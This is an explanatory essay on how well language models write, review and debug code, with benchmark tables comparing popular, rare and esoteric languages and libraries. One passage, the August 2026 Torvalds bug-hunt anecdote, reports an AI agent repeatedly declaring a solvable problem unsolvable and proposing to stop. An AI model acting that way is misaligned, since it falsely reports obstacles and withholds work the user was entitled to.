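# Where large language models help with software work: finding bugs, reviewing code and writing new code

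## The Stack Overflow heuristic and the work it is about

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is source code or discussion of it, so models that answer questions in English can also write programs, explain them, search them for faults and comment on changes to them. Programmers began using models this way in large numbers after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and two rules of thumb grew out of the experience. The first is that a model helps with a task roughly to the extent that someone has already answered it in public, especially on the website Stack Overflow. The second is that it is safer to use a model to check code than to write it.

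Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008, is a question-and-answer site for programmers. Somebody might ask, for example, how to turn the text "03/04/26" into a date in Python. Others post answers, usually with a few lines of code to copy. Readers vote the answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. *How Close Is ChatGPT to Developer Judgment* (Reis, Maia and Dantas, 2025) reports that the site held about 24 million questions and 36 million answers by June 2025. The number of new questions has fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared, but the archive is still there.

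Programmers compared language models with Stack Overflow because they brought both the same questions. They used to paste an error message into a search engine, read the top few answers and adapt a snippet; a chat model returns the snippet already adapted. In a July 2024 thread on the technology forum Slashdot, titled *How Good Is ChatGPT at Coding, Really?*, commenters rated ChatGPT about as good as Stack Overflow. One warned that relying on either for bigger problems would go badly.

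### What a model has learned and what it is given

Before anyone uses a large language model, it learns from a collection of text and code called its training data. During training, the model gets a stretch of text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, many billions of numbers, to make the true continuation slightly more probable, and repeats this over the whole collection. The Linux developer Sasha Levin described the result as a pattern-matching engine with a large number of parameters, in a conference talk reported in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025).

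Reis and colleagues accidentally found that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had evidently memorised the ID numbers of some Stack Overflow answers in training. They gave it 776 questions about Java, each with five real answers, and asked it to pick the best. In an early version of the study, they labelled the answers with their true Stack Overflow IDs. For 96 of the questions, about 12%, the model replied with an ID that was not on the list but belonged to another genuine answer to the same question. This is good evidence about what the model had absorbed, but it shows little about how well the model codes, since recalling an answer's number doesn't require the ability to write a correct answer.

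A model also has its context, which is whatever it reads during a task, such as the request, some files, a manual or an error message. Context does not change the parameters, but it can supply a fact that the training data lacked, such as the date format one company invented for its own invoices.

Models no longer learn to code by prediction alone. *2025*, Simon Willison's yearly review of language models on his weblog (Willison, 2025), dates a further kind of training to OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024. In this training, the model attempts problems, an automatic check marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Any automatic check that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones is an oracle. Examples include tests, compilers (programs that translate source code for the machine and reject code that breaks the language's rules) and reproducible crashes.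 Programming has many oracles, so a model can now practise on problems whose solutions nobody has posted.

### The heuristic in a form that can fail

The Stack Overflow heuristic seems to have no single inventor. Programmers repeat it in blog posts and comment threads in slightly different words. The loosest versions are hard to test because almost any task resembles something on the internet. A testable version is that a language model does better on a task when more worked public answers resemble it. If that is right, a model should do worse on the same exercise in an obscure language than in a popular one, and worse on a puzzle that appeared after its training data ended than on an equally hard one that appeared before.

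Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, gave one of the fuller early statements of this heuristic in January 2024. He wrote that models at most interpolate within the space of programs they have seen. He found GPT-4 a great help in Python but nearly useless for systems programming in C, the lower-level language used for databases and operating systems. His example was a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records which items belong to a set, with occasional false positives. It runs each item through several hash functions, which turn text into numbers. GPT-4's program included the standard formula for the number of hash functions, which gives four for the size he had requested, but it supplied only two, and they were very similar. GPT-4 gave a better answer when he asked only for the hashing. He blamed weak reasoning, and possibly too few good sources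 and too many bad ones.

The same post contains cases that don't fit a strict reading of the heuristic, in which a model can only reproduce what somebody has posted. For example, GPT-4 wrote a script that grouped antirez's Airbnb bookings by month and allowed for cleaning fees, and it got the script right on the first try. Its training data surely included similar scripts, but almost certainly none for that file format and that grouping. So antirez's experience supports a graded rule, that a model does better the more a task resembles code in its training data.

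In his April 2024 post *How I use LLMs to program*, Malte Skarupke compared LLMs with Stack Overflow as a user of both. He had used the site constantly as a beginner and only occasionally later, and he saw the same pattern with models. Interns kept a chat window open all day, while he opened one about once a week. He found models most useful for languages he seldom wrote, such as the database language SQL, and for pointing him to algorithms he had not heard of. He complained that a model is trained on experts' writing but is not an expert itself, and would repeat the claims of a paper whose method no practitioner uses as confidently as it recommended the standard solution.

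*Coding with LLMs*, an undated post by Noah Read, suggests a mechanism. He argued that the internet is full of small answers to small problems but has very few accounts of the approaches people tried, why those failed and what they settled on. A model trained on this text should be good at carrying out a plan and poor at finding one, which is what Read saw in a week of heavy use. This claim is narrower than the general heuristic because it concerns a particular kind of missing text, and more text of the usual kind would not fix the problem.

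Plentiful training data did not guarantee success either. *When LLMs Don't Work for Coding* (AkitaOnRails, 2025) proposes that models are good at "copy and paste", meaning code they have met repeatedly in training. But in the same post, models failed at a tiny test project that required them to tidy messy code and add tests. The project was in Python, chosen because the training data must contain so much of it. Andrej Karpathy's later report that coding agents were little use on nanochat, his compact and unusual chatbot code, fits the heuristic better. All of these are individual programmers' impressions, and none of them compared tasks that differed only in how much public material existed.

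For a common problem, Stack Overflow offers several solutions of different ages, so it can be unclear which one counts as the public answer, and a model has to choose among them. When Reis and colleagues replaced the ID numbers with plain labels, GPT-4.1 chose the accepted answer for 56% of the questions, compared with 20% expected from blind guessing. In the other 343 cases, two human raters judged 235 of its choices to be good answers. In one of the disagreements, which concerned dates, the accepted answer relied on Joda-Time, an add-on library, while the model chose an answer that used Java's standard library.

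### Writing, bug finding and code review

Both rules speak of "code" and "helping" as if these were one activity. A small function shows how different the jobs are.

```python
from datetime import datetime

def parse_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%y").date()
```

The date-parsing function takes text such as "03/04/26", reads it as month, day and two-digit year, and returns 4 March 2026. The first job is to write this function, which means the model is given a description of the behaviour and produces new code. People have answered this request many times on Stack Overflow, so the heuristic predicts that a model will manage it easily. It predicts more difficulty with a date format that a company invented for its own invoices.

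Bug finding means searching existing code for faults without focusing on a particular change. The input is the code, and the output is a list of suspected faults. The function above has a fault that may go unnoticed for years. Python reads two-digit years from 00 to 68 as belonging to this century, so a customer born on 4 March 1965 is recorded as born in 2065. A bug that an attacker could use to do harm is called a vulnerability. For example, suppose a later version of the function used a badly built search pattern that took hours to process certain long, malformed inputs. Anyone on the internet could then stall the company's server by typing one of those inputs into a form.

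Code review starts from a proposed change, which programmers usually submit as a pull request, and ends with a decision to merge, reject or revise it. Say a colleague wants to support European customers, who put the day before the month. The new version tries to read each date month-first and, if that fails, day-first. It handles "25/12/26" correctly, because there is no twenty-fifth month, but it still reads a European's "03/04/26" as 4 March instead of 3 April, without raising an error. A reviewer has to spot this from the change and its purpose, and has to stay quiet when a change is fine. Ten suspicions of which two are real may be a good result when hunting for bugs, but if a reviewer does that on every pull request, people will soon stop reading the comments.

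Models do all three jobs in a chat window, where a person pastes code in and copies answers out. A coding agent can also read and edit files, run commands and respond to the results in a loop. For example, an agent told that some birthdays are in the future might search the project for `parse_date`, write a test with the year 65, run it and get 2065, then change the function and run all the tests again. After each step, the software around the model adds the command's output to the context, and the model generates its next step from the longer text. The loop stops when the model outputs a message that the work is finished or when the run reaches a limit on time or cost.

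An agent can therefore recover from an initial mistake if something in the loop exposes it. Willison (2025) suspected that he got more out of models than many people he met online because nearly all his code had automated tests. If a model wrote convoluted code, he could run the tests to see whether it worked, then have the model tidy it and check that the tests still passed. But tests can miss errors in cases they don't cover. A suite whose only European date is 25 December, for example, would pass the faulty change to `parse_date`.

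### Checking before writing

The best-known statements of the rule that models are better used to check code than to write it came somewhat later. In May 2025 Willison (2025) quoted the programmer Luke Kanies, who found models useful in several areas but superb at locating a mistake he knew he had made but could not see. He said they cut ten minutes of staring at files to thirty seconds. That July antirez reported that reviews by Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude had removed many bugs from his new code for Redis before it reached any user. But he warned, in a passage that Willison (2025) highlighted, that models left alone with nontrivial goals tended to write fragile programs that were larger than necessary.

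The most prominent advocate was Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and still decides what goes into it. Corbet (2025), in *Leading items* for the Linux news site LWN, reported on his remarks at a conference in Japan in December 2025. Torvalds said that language models were, at that point, not all that interesting for writing kernel code but more interesting for maintenance. He was referring to projects at several companies that used models to check patches (proposed changes to the kernel) for problems. He also said he hated the hype.

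Torvalds went further at a meeting of senior kernel maintainers on 10 December. Another developer had shown him a machine review of a patch that raised all of his own objections and a few more, and he called it "stunning", according to LWN's *Leading items* of 18 December 2025. Jens Axboe, another maintainer at the meeting, had given three human reviewers a five-line patch with a known bug, a reversed condition in a test. None of them found the bug, but the automated tool did. Although these are anecdotes, and people bring the striking ones to meetings, they come from people who read patches for a living and had no product to sell.

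An LWN reader who posts as iabervon (2025) offered an explanation for why checking should be easier than writing for a program that predicts text. A model is good at picking out the statistically least likely part of a program and reporting it as the problem. That part is often the bug a programmer has overlooked for an hour, because the programmer has been reading the code as if it were the predictable, correct version. The explanation fits Axboe's reversed condition well, but not the European date, where every line of the change looks ordinary and the fault lies in what customers mean by "03/04/26". As iabervon pointed out, the method also produces bad reviews of correct patches, since some part of a patch will always be the least likely.

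A model can only recognise unusual code if it has a good sense of what is usual, which it gets from training data. The explanation therefore implies, though its author does not say so, that models might be worse at checking code as well as writing it in languages with few public examples.

A simpler reason for the rule is that someone can test a false alarm and discard it, while wrong code that nobody catches reaches users.

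Skarupke's post of April 2024 conflicts with the checking rule. He spent most of his days on maintenance, meaning debugging, reorganising code and adding small features, and had no idea how to use a model for any of it. He and Torvalds disagree partly because they mean different things by "maintenance", which for Torvalds was mostly reading other people's patches and for Skarupke was editing code. The rest of the disagreement is due to the tools Skarupke had. He wished for what amounts to a coding agent, a tool he could point at a directory of files, tell which types to change, and trust to update every place affected.

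### The models behind the rules

Nearly everything above is based on models much weaker than those of late 2026. GPT-4 wrote Sanfilippo's Bloom filter, and Torvalds made his December 2025 remarks only weeks after a jump in quality. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) dates that jump to the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. It was the first model with which his coding agent generally produced the right result by default. OpenAI's models of the same month had a similar effect on OpenAI's own coding agent, and Willison counts two further jumps since.

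Some of the people who stated the rules have since changed their views. In January 2026 antirez wrote that the best models could complete large subtasks or medium-sized projects almost unassisted, given good hints about the result. Two years earlier he had found them nearly useless for his own C code. Also in January 2026, Torvalds had an agent write a Python program for displaying audio samples, admitting that he knew little Python. By July he was telling Linux developers, in a message that Willison reproduced, that AI was clearly a useful tool and that this might not have been so clear even a year before.

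The Linux kernel has begun to include machine-written code. In *AI in Linux*, DeVault (2026) counted just over 1,200 changes tagged as AI-assisted since September 2025. Most were patches that a model had written or helped to write. Torvalds merges around 12,000 changes every nine or ten weeks, so the tagged share is roughly 2%. The true share may be higher, because the maintainers encourage the tag but don't enforce it.

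In August 2026 Torvalds described a long hunt for a bug in a graphics driver, in which an AI did much of the tedious work. Several times it said the problem couldn't be solved and suggested writing a report instead. He told it to continue, and it kept adding debugging code and analysing the output. He also let it write the note that accompanied the fix.

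## Why models do better with widely used languages and libraries

Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after every prediction, which by itself favors common patterns. A line of code that occurs in a million files moves the parameters in the same direction a million times, while one that occurs in twenty files does so only twenty times. Because all text shares the same parameters, training on similar but more common code can also move them back. The model ends up assigning the common line a high probability and the rare line a low one, sometimes even where the rare line is correct.

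When a model writes code, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and picks one of the likelier ones. This step doesn't include checking whether a function exists. If the training data held little about a library, the likeliest continuation often comes from a similar, better-known library. The result looks plausible because it would correctly do the same job in that library.

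Take pandas and Polars, two Python libraries for working with tables of data. Polars is the newer of the two and has much less public code behind it. These lines compute the average score for each ID:

```python
df.groupby("id")["score"].mean()               # pandas
df.group_by("id").agg(pl.col("score").mean())  # Polars
```

Suppose a model is working on a program that uses Polars and has just written `df.`. The word "polars" at the top of the file makes `group_by` more likely to come next. But in the training data, a table called `df`, a column called "id" and a request for an average all appear far more often near `groupby`, the pandas spelling. If the training data has too little Polars code for the first clue to outweigh the others, the model writes `groupby`, and the program may not run.

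The Polars guide to generating code with language models uses this mistake as its example. It calls `groupby` outdated because Polars once used that name too. Old Polars code and pandas code therefore both lead the model to write `groupby`.

The mistake has become much rarer. In *Fluent, not native*, a post on the Polars company's blog, Nieuwdorp (2026) recalled that a year earlier models had often mixed the two libraries and produced code that didn't run. In June 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 translate 33 pandas programs, and 31 of the translations ran and gave matching results. One of the other two failed because of a missing import, and the other because it referred to a column incorrectly.

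Three of the translations were correct but kept the structure of the pandas original. For instance, the model built a second table of five-minute averages and joined it back, which Polars can do in one step. The pandas code was in the model's context, so some of that influence came from the task rather than from training. Nieuwdorp pointed out that people who move from pandas do the same.

A line of pandas code can run in Polars and give a different answer, because Polars has no index (the row labels that pandas attaches to a table) and treats two kinds of missing value differently. Such a mistake is harder to notice than a wrong function name, which causes an error. According to Polars' migration advice, translation errors come from differences like these more than from syntax.

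### From Python to Racket

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison across languages. Its title refers to the saying that the rich get richer. The researchers collected 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge, and asked five models to solve each one in nine languages. They submitted the resulting 135,495 programs to LeetCode unchanged. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solved on its first attempt.

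| Language | Public projects with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 67.9% | 62.9% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% | 45.6% | 38.6% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% | 68.6% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8% | 68.6% | 64.3% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
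| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 50.2% | 55.9% | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 47.1% | 38.4% | 21.7% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 51.8% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 17.1% | 11.1% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Every model did far worse in the two obscure languages than in the other seven, except that Qwen3-Turbo did equally badly in Rust. Among those seven, a language's popularity is a much weaker predictor of how well models do. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better in Go than in JavaScript, which has almost four times as many projects, and better in Rust than in C. More public code may therefore add little beyond a certain amount, at least for exercises of this kind.

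The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how its performance changes as problems get harder and how often the judge rejected its programs because they would not compile.

| Language | Easy | Medium | Hard | Compile errors, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 80% | 72% | 46% | 0% |
| JavaScript | 77% | 69% | 41% | 0% |
| Java | 80% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| C++ | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| Go | 71% | 49% | 30% | 46% |
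| C | 75% | 61% | 37% | 33% |
| Rust | 66% | 55% | 30% | 44% |
| Erlang | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 94% |
| Racket | 31% | 16% | 6% | 73% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved easy problems about 2.6 times as often in Python as in Racket, and hard ones nearly eight times as often. No model solved more than 60% of the hard problems in any language, so Gu and colleagues can't be right when they also describe the gap as growing to between 58 and 95 percentage points on those problems.

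They read the compile errors as a sign that models have not learned the basic syntax of rare languages, while in popular ones they write valid programs with the wrong logic. The results for Erlang and Racket fit the claim about rare languages, but Java and C++ don't fit the claim about popular ones, because nearly four-fifths of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures there were also compile errors. Python and JavaScript show no compile errors only because the judge doesn't compile them separately, so it counts syntax errors as runtime errors.

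A quarter of Java programs failing to compile is a surprisingly bad result for a 2025 model, and so is Gemini 2.0 Flash's failure on all 765 easy problems in Erlang. LeetCode requires each answer to have a particular function name and layout, so some of these programs may have contained sound code but failed because of their format. If so, the real gap between languages is smaller than the one in the tables, though probably still large.

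Gu and colleagues then tested whole web applications instead of exercises. They had three coding agents, two running Claude Sonnet 4 and one running GPT-5, build 17 ordinary applications, such as a ticket-booking site and a library catalogue. The agents built each application with each of six combinations of frameworks, which are ready-made structures for building applications. The experimenter only passed error messages back until the application worked or the agent reached a limit. Agents completed most of the applications with three well-established combinations, often in one to three attempts. With Svelte and FastAPI, or SolidJS and Actix, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked.

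FastAPI is well known. By the study's figures, it has slightly more stars on the code-hosting site GitHub than Django, one of the frameworks the agent handled well, but only about a fifth as many questions on Stack Overflow. This fits the Stack Overflow heuristic, but it is only one comparison, and the combinations also differed in how many separate parts the agent had to connect.

In another eight tasks, the agents needed one or two corrections with mainstream tools and five to ten with niche ones. These counts are hard to use because the lettering in the paper's appendix marks Python with FastAPI, a mainstream combination, as the niche option in two of the eight tasks.

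### Languages with almost no public code

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests an extreme case with five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that operate on a tape of numbers. Befunge-98 programs are two-dimensional grids that the computer reads in any of four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Unlambda has no variables, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. Depending on the language, Python has from 340 to more than 60,000 times as many public repositories (project folders on GitHub).

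The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and models have to solve each one in all five languages. A program passes only if it gets six tests exactly right. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the esoteric languages, and every success there came from the 20 easiest problems.

Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting. All of them supplied the language's documentation. One added three solved examples, and another let the model revise its program up to five times after reading the output of an interpreter, the program that runs the code. The last two added a second model as critic, or divided the work among a planner, a coder and a critic. Befunge-98 gave the best results:

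| Model | Documentation only | Three examples | Interpreter output | Output and critic | Planner, coder and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 6.2% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best score in Brainfuck was 6.2%, again from GPT-5.4 with interpreter output. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, and the best results were one problem out of 80 in Unlambda and two out of 80 in Shakespeare. Across all languages, the solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

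In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before running because they were invalid. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it wrote mostly valid programs, but many did the wrong thing. Sharma and Chopra attributed the difference to how rare the languages are, with the model getting the grammar wrong first in the rarest ones. Their repository counts don't quite fit this explanation, because Befunge-98 has fewer repositories (86) than Whitespace (125).

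Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up, reported much higher scores for the strongest agents. The researchers gave coding agents the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could run programs as often as they liked and submit three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Weaker agents scored much lower: 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, 24.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11.3% for Kimi K2.5. Three of the six agents solved every problem in Whitespace.

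For tasks in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. When asked to add two integers, for example, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. In Python it could name each memory cell and reuse the same arithmetic routine, which Brainfuck doesn't allow.

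When Sharma and colleagues barred models from writing programs to generate Brainfuck code, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python. Written advice about the method hardly helped the weaker agents, but with a small library of ready-made generator code, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 problems to 64.

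These results refute the strict form of the heuristic, at least for small exercises in a language with a complete specification and an interpreter. But the agents succeeded largely by doing most of the work in a language with many public examples. They also solved 27 and 29 problems by hand, far more than GPT-5.4 solved with five revisions, so unlimited experimentation seems to have helped too.

### Outdated functions and familiar packages

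Few programmers use obscure languages such as Brainfuck, but all of them use libraries, and even popular languages have many that are rarely used. A company's private code is the extreme case. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) describes a test of four small models from 2023 and 2024, using 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project. The models invented functions in 12.75% of calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of calls to the project's own code. They could not be expected to know the private function names, but they wrote the calls anyway.

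A library that changes over time is harder for a model than its popularity suggests, because the training data mixes code for all its versions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study of eight Python libraries in which 25–38% of the relevant calls used deprecated functions, which the maintainers had marked for removal. On a benchmark that required code for a particular version, the best models of mid-2025 succeeded only about half the time.

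Newer models do better but still have this weakness. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three scientific libraries for Python. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on functions that had stayed the same in every version and 86.4 on those that had been added, removed or altered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was widest in the latest library releases, and stating the version in the request did not help.

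When models chose the wrong function, they most often picked another real function from the same library. Cipollone and colleagues found that models defaulted to functions that appear often in public code and exist in most versions, the same kind of substitution as writing `groupby` for `group_by`. They tested models without tools and with extended reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on for three models raised their scores, but the gap still grew from release to release. An agent could look up the documentation, but it may not do so if the familiar function still runs.

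Models also have to choose which libraries to use. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, gave six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow and recorded which libraries the answers used. The third-party libraries had a median age of almost eight years and a median of 6,962 GitHub stars. The researchers repeated the test with 71 questions from a newer set that was unlikely to be in the models' training data, and the medians were eight and a half years and 10,400 stars. Neither difference was statistically significant, and none of the models invented a library.

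So the preference for established packages does not depend on having memorized the particular question. It's a sensible default for most users, since old and popular libraries tend to work. But the study can't show how much of the preference comes from the models, because many Stack Overflow questions already name the library the person is using. Gu and colleagues cite a clearer sign of bias from Twist and colleagues, who found that models chose Python 58% of the time for tasks where speed was critical and a language such as Rust might have been better.

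### Is frequency the cause?

Popular languages have more public code than obscure ones, but they also have better tools and clearer error messages, and many are older. Python is also easier to write than C or Rust, for people and possibly for models. Comparing success rates by language therefore doesn't show how much each of these differences matters.

LeetCode results are also hard to interpret because people publish solutions to its problems, mostly in popular languages. A model may therefore remember a Python answer but have to work out the Racket one. Gu and colleagues said they chose newly released tasks from 2025 to limit this, but their set has 3,011 problems, which seems too many for all of them to be new. Memorised answers would still support the Stack Overflow heuristic, but they would be weak evidence of how well a model can use Python on a new problem.

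EsoLang-Bench shows that the problems themselves were not too hard, since the same models solved them in Python. But its languages are both rare and deliberately awkward, and Sharma and Chopra name the awkwardness as the more important reason for the benchmark's difficulty. In an appendix, they nevertheless argue that scarcity is the main cause, because models can solve olympiad mathematics and other very hard problems. This is evidence that models can reason about hard things in general, but it doesn't show that Brainfuck would be easy if the internet were full of it, since few people who know the language well would choose to write a sorting program in it.

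A better design is to keep the language fixed and count how often each function appears in public code. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* for Python functions that control Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. They wrote 622 new tasks, each requiring a particular function, and counted how often that function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. They considered a call valid if it named the right function and supplied acceptable arguments.

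| Model | Over 100 appearances | 11–100 | 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.0% | 22.7% | 5.2% |

All the tasks here are in Python and of the same general kind, so differences between languages cannot explain the decline. The StarCoder2 row is especially informative because that model was trained on The Stack v2, whereas for GPT-4o the dataset is only a guess at the training data. Larger models needed fewer examples. The large version of DeepSeekCoder did almost as well on functions that appeared 11–100 times as the small version did on the most common ones.

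Rare functions may also be newer or more complicated than common ones. Jain and colleagues tried to reduce that problem by choosing functions of varied complexity in each group. The models they tested date from 2024. I expect current ones to need even fewer examples, though LibEvoBench suggests that the effect has not disappeared.

*Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (2023) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of training data. The researchers trained some small models on the natural mix of languages on GitHub and others on a more balanced mix. Balancing improved results in low-resource languages, the ones with little public code, by nearly 40% on the study's measure. The languages and their tools were the same for both groups of models, so the difference in training data must have caused the improvement. Results in popular languages got somewhat worse, but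 the drop was much smaller in the 4-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one.

*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that a training mixture chosen to exploit similarities between languages did better on average than an even split for the same amount of computing. What a model learns from one language carries over to others like it. Sharma and Chopra mention an earlier test with Pyth, an obscure relative of Python, in which solved examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%, compared with almost no gain in the stranger languages they tested themselves. Similarity to a familiar language can therefore help a model with one it has seldom seen, although similarity between libraries also leads models to write pandas code in Polars programs.

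Sharma and Chopra say that settling the question would require inventing a language of ordinary difficulty and training some models on more of it than others. Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages designed for practical use, come closer to these conditions than Brainfuck does, and the next section covers them.

### When fewer people ask in public

If public examples make models better, the steep fall in new Stack Overflow questions since ChatGPT appeared could eventually make models worse at new technology. Someone who has trouble with a new library will probably ask a model in a private chat, where nobody else can read any answer they find, and that answer may never reach another model's training data.

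Gu and colleagues describe a related feedback loop. Models work best with popular frameworks, so developers who rely on models choose those frameworks and publish more code that uses them, and the next models train on that code. Their experiments support only the first step. They did not measure whether anyone changed frameworks because of a model, and they acknowledge they can't separate the effect of AI from the advantages that popular tools already had.

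The experience with Polars suggests that the loop can be broken, since models went from frequent mistakes to 31 correct translations out of 33 in about a year. Besides Stack Overflow, models can learn from source code and manuals, which people still publish, and they can now also practise against automatic tests. Accounts of what went wrong for somebody and how they fixed it may become scarcer, since Stack Overflow had many of them and manuals mostly leave them out.

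Library makers have started to write for models. Polars publishes a package of instructions that coding agents can load and a server through which they can search its documentation. Nieuwdorp suggested that maintainers should also publish good examples in the hope that these end up in training data, and offered his own post as one. He noted that a growing number of developers first see Polars code in the output of a language model. If they publish that code, later models will learn Polars partly from the output of earlier ones, including code written in the style of pandas.

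## What documentation, source code and tests add when the model is given them

Material in the context can make up for missing training data. A model given a page of the Polars manual is far more likely to write `group_by` than one relying on training alone, though it needs the page again for the next task.

The material that helps depends on the mistake. Suppose a company writes the date on its invoices as "26W10-3", the third day of the tenth week of 2026, and wants a version of `parse_date` that reads it. An example in the prompt, such as "26W10-3 is 4 March 2026", conveys the pattern but doesn't show which year a week belongs to when it spans two. The company's manual may state that a week belongs to the year that contains its Thursday, which makes 1 January 2027 "26W53-5". The manual helps only if it includes this rule and the model is given the right page.

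Error messages catch only some mistakes. If the model uses the pattern `%yW%V-%u`, Python stops and recommends a different code for the year. If it uses `%yW%W-%u`, which counts weeks from the first Monday in January, the function runs without an error and returns 11 March, a week too late. A test that expects 4 March would catch this. The company may have an old program that reads the invoices. A programmer can run it on any date and see the answer, which makes it the most complete specification of the format. If the program has faults, a faithful copy will have them too.

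### Teaching models Gleam and MoonBit

Gleam and MoonBit are rare without being awkward like Brainfuck, and their grammar resembles that of mainstream languages. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated three sets of programming exercises into both languages, which took them about 340 hours, and gave them to four models from 2024 and early 2025. On the hardest set, with 227 problems, the two OpenAI models had these pass@1 scores:

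| Language | Public repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Across all four models, scores ranged from 59% to 89% in Python and Java, from 27% to 84% in the next five languages, and from 0% to about 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. The difference in training data was even larger than the repository counts suggest, because the training data of GPT-4o and o3-mini ended in October 2023, and even in March 2024 GitHub had only 560 repositories for Gleam and seven for MoonBit.

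Most of the failed programs in the two new languages broke the language's grammar, including about two-thirds of GPT-4o's and up to 90% of o3-mini's. In the established languages, the share was usually below 10%. The models did somewhat better on the two easier sets, scoring up to 20%, partly because some exercises need almost no knowledge of the language. For one that asks for the volume of a cube, the prompt supplied the first line of the function, and the rest, `return l * l * l;`, is the same in Java.

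Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach the models. For examples, a search picked the five public functions most similar to the task and put them in the prompt. For documentation, a second model broke the task into steps, wrote a question for each step, such as how to sort a list, and summarised the paragraphs that a search returned. They tried every method on one model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, with 32 billion parameters. Its scores on the hardest set were:

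| Help | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar examples | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Manual written for these exercises | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning on described functions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training and weight transfer | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The row for the manual is the most informative about context. A search can return the wrong page, so the researchers collected everything the exercises required into one short document for each language and checked it by hand. Even with this manual, the model failed more than nine times in ten. On one of the easier sets, the same manual raised its score from 6% to 16% in Gleam and from 11% to 32% in MoonBit.

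The remaining methods change the model's parameters. Fine-tuning trained the model on descriptions paired with matching functions, but the public code contained few such pairs. Further pre-training used whole files and the official documentation, which came to 28 million tokens (words and pieces of words) for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. Across the two models trained this way, scores on the hardest set ranged from 4% to 26% and averaged about 15%.

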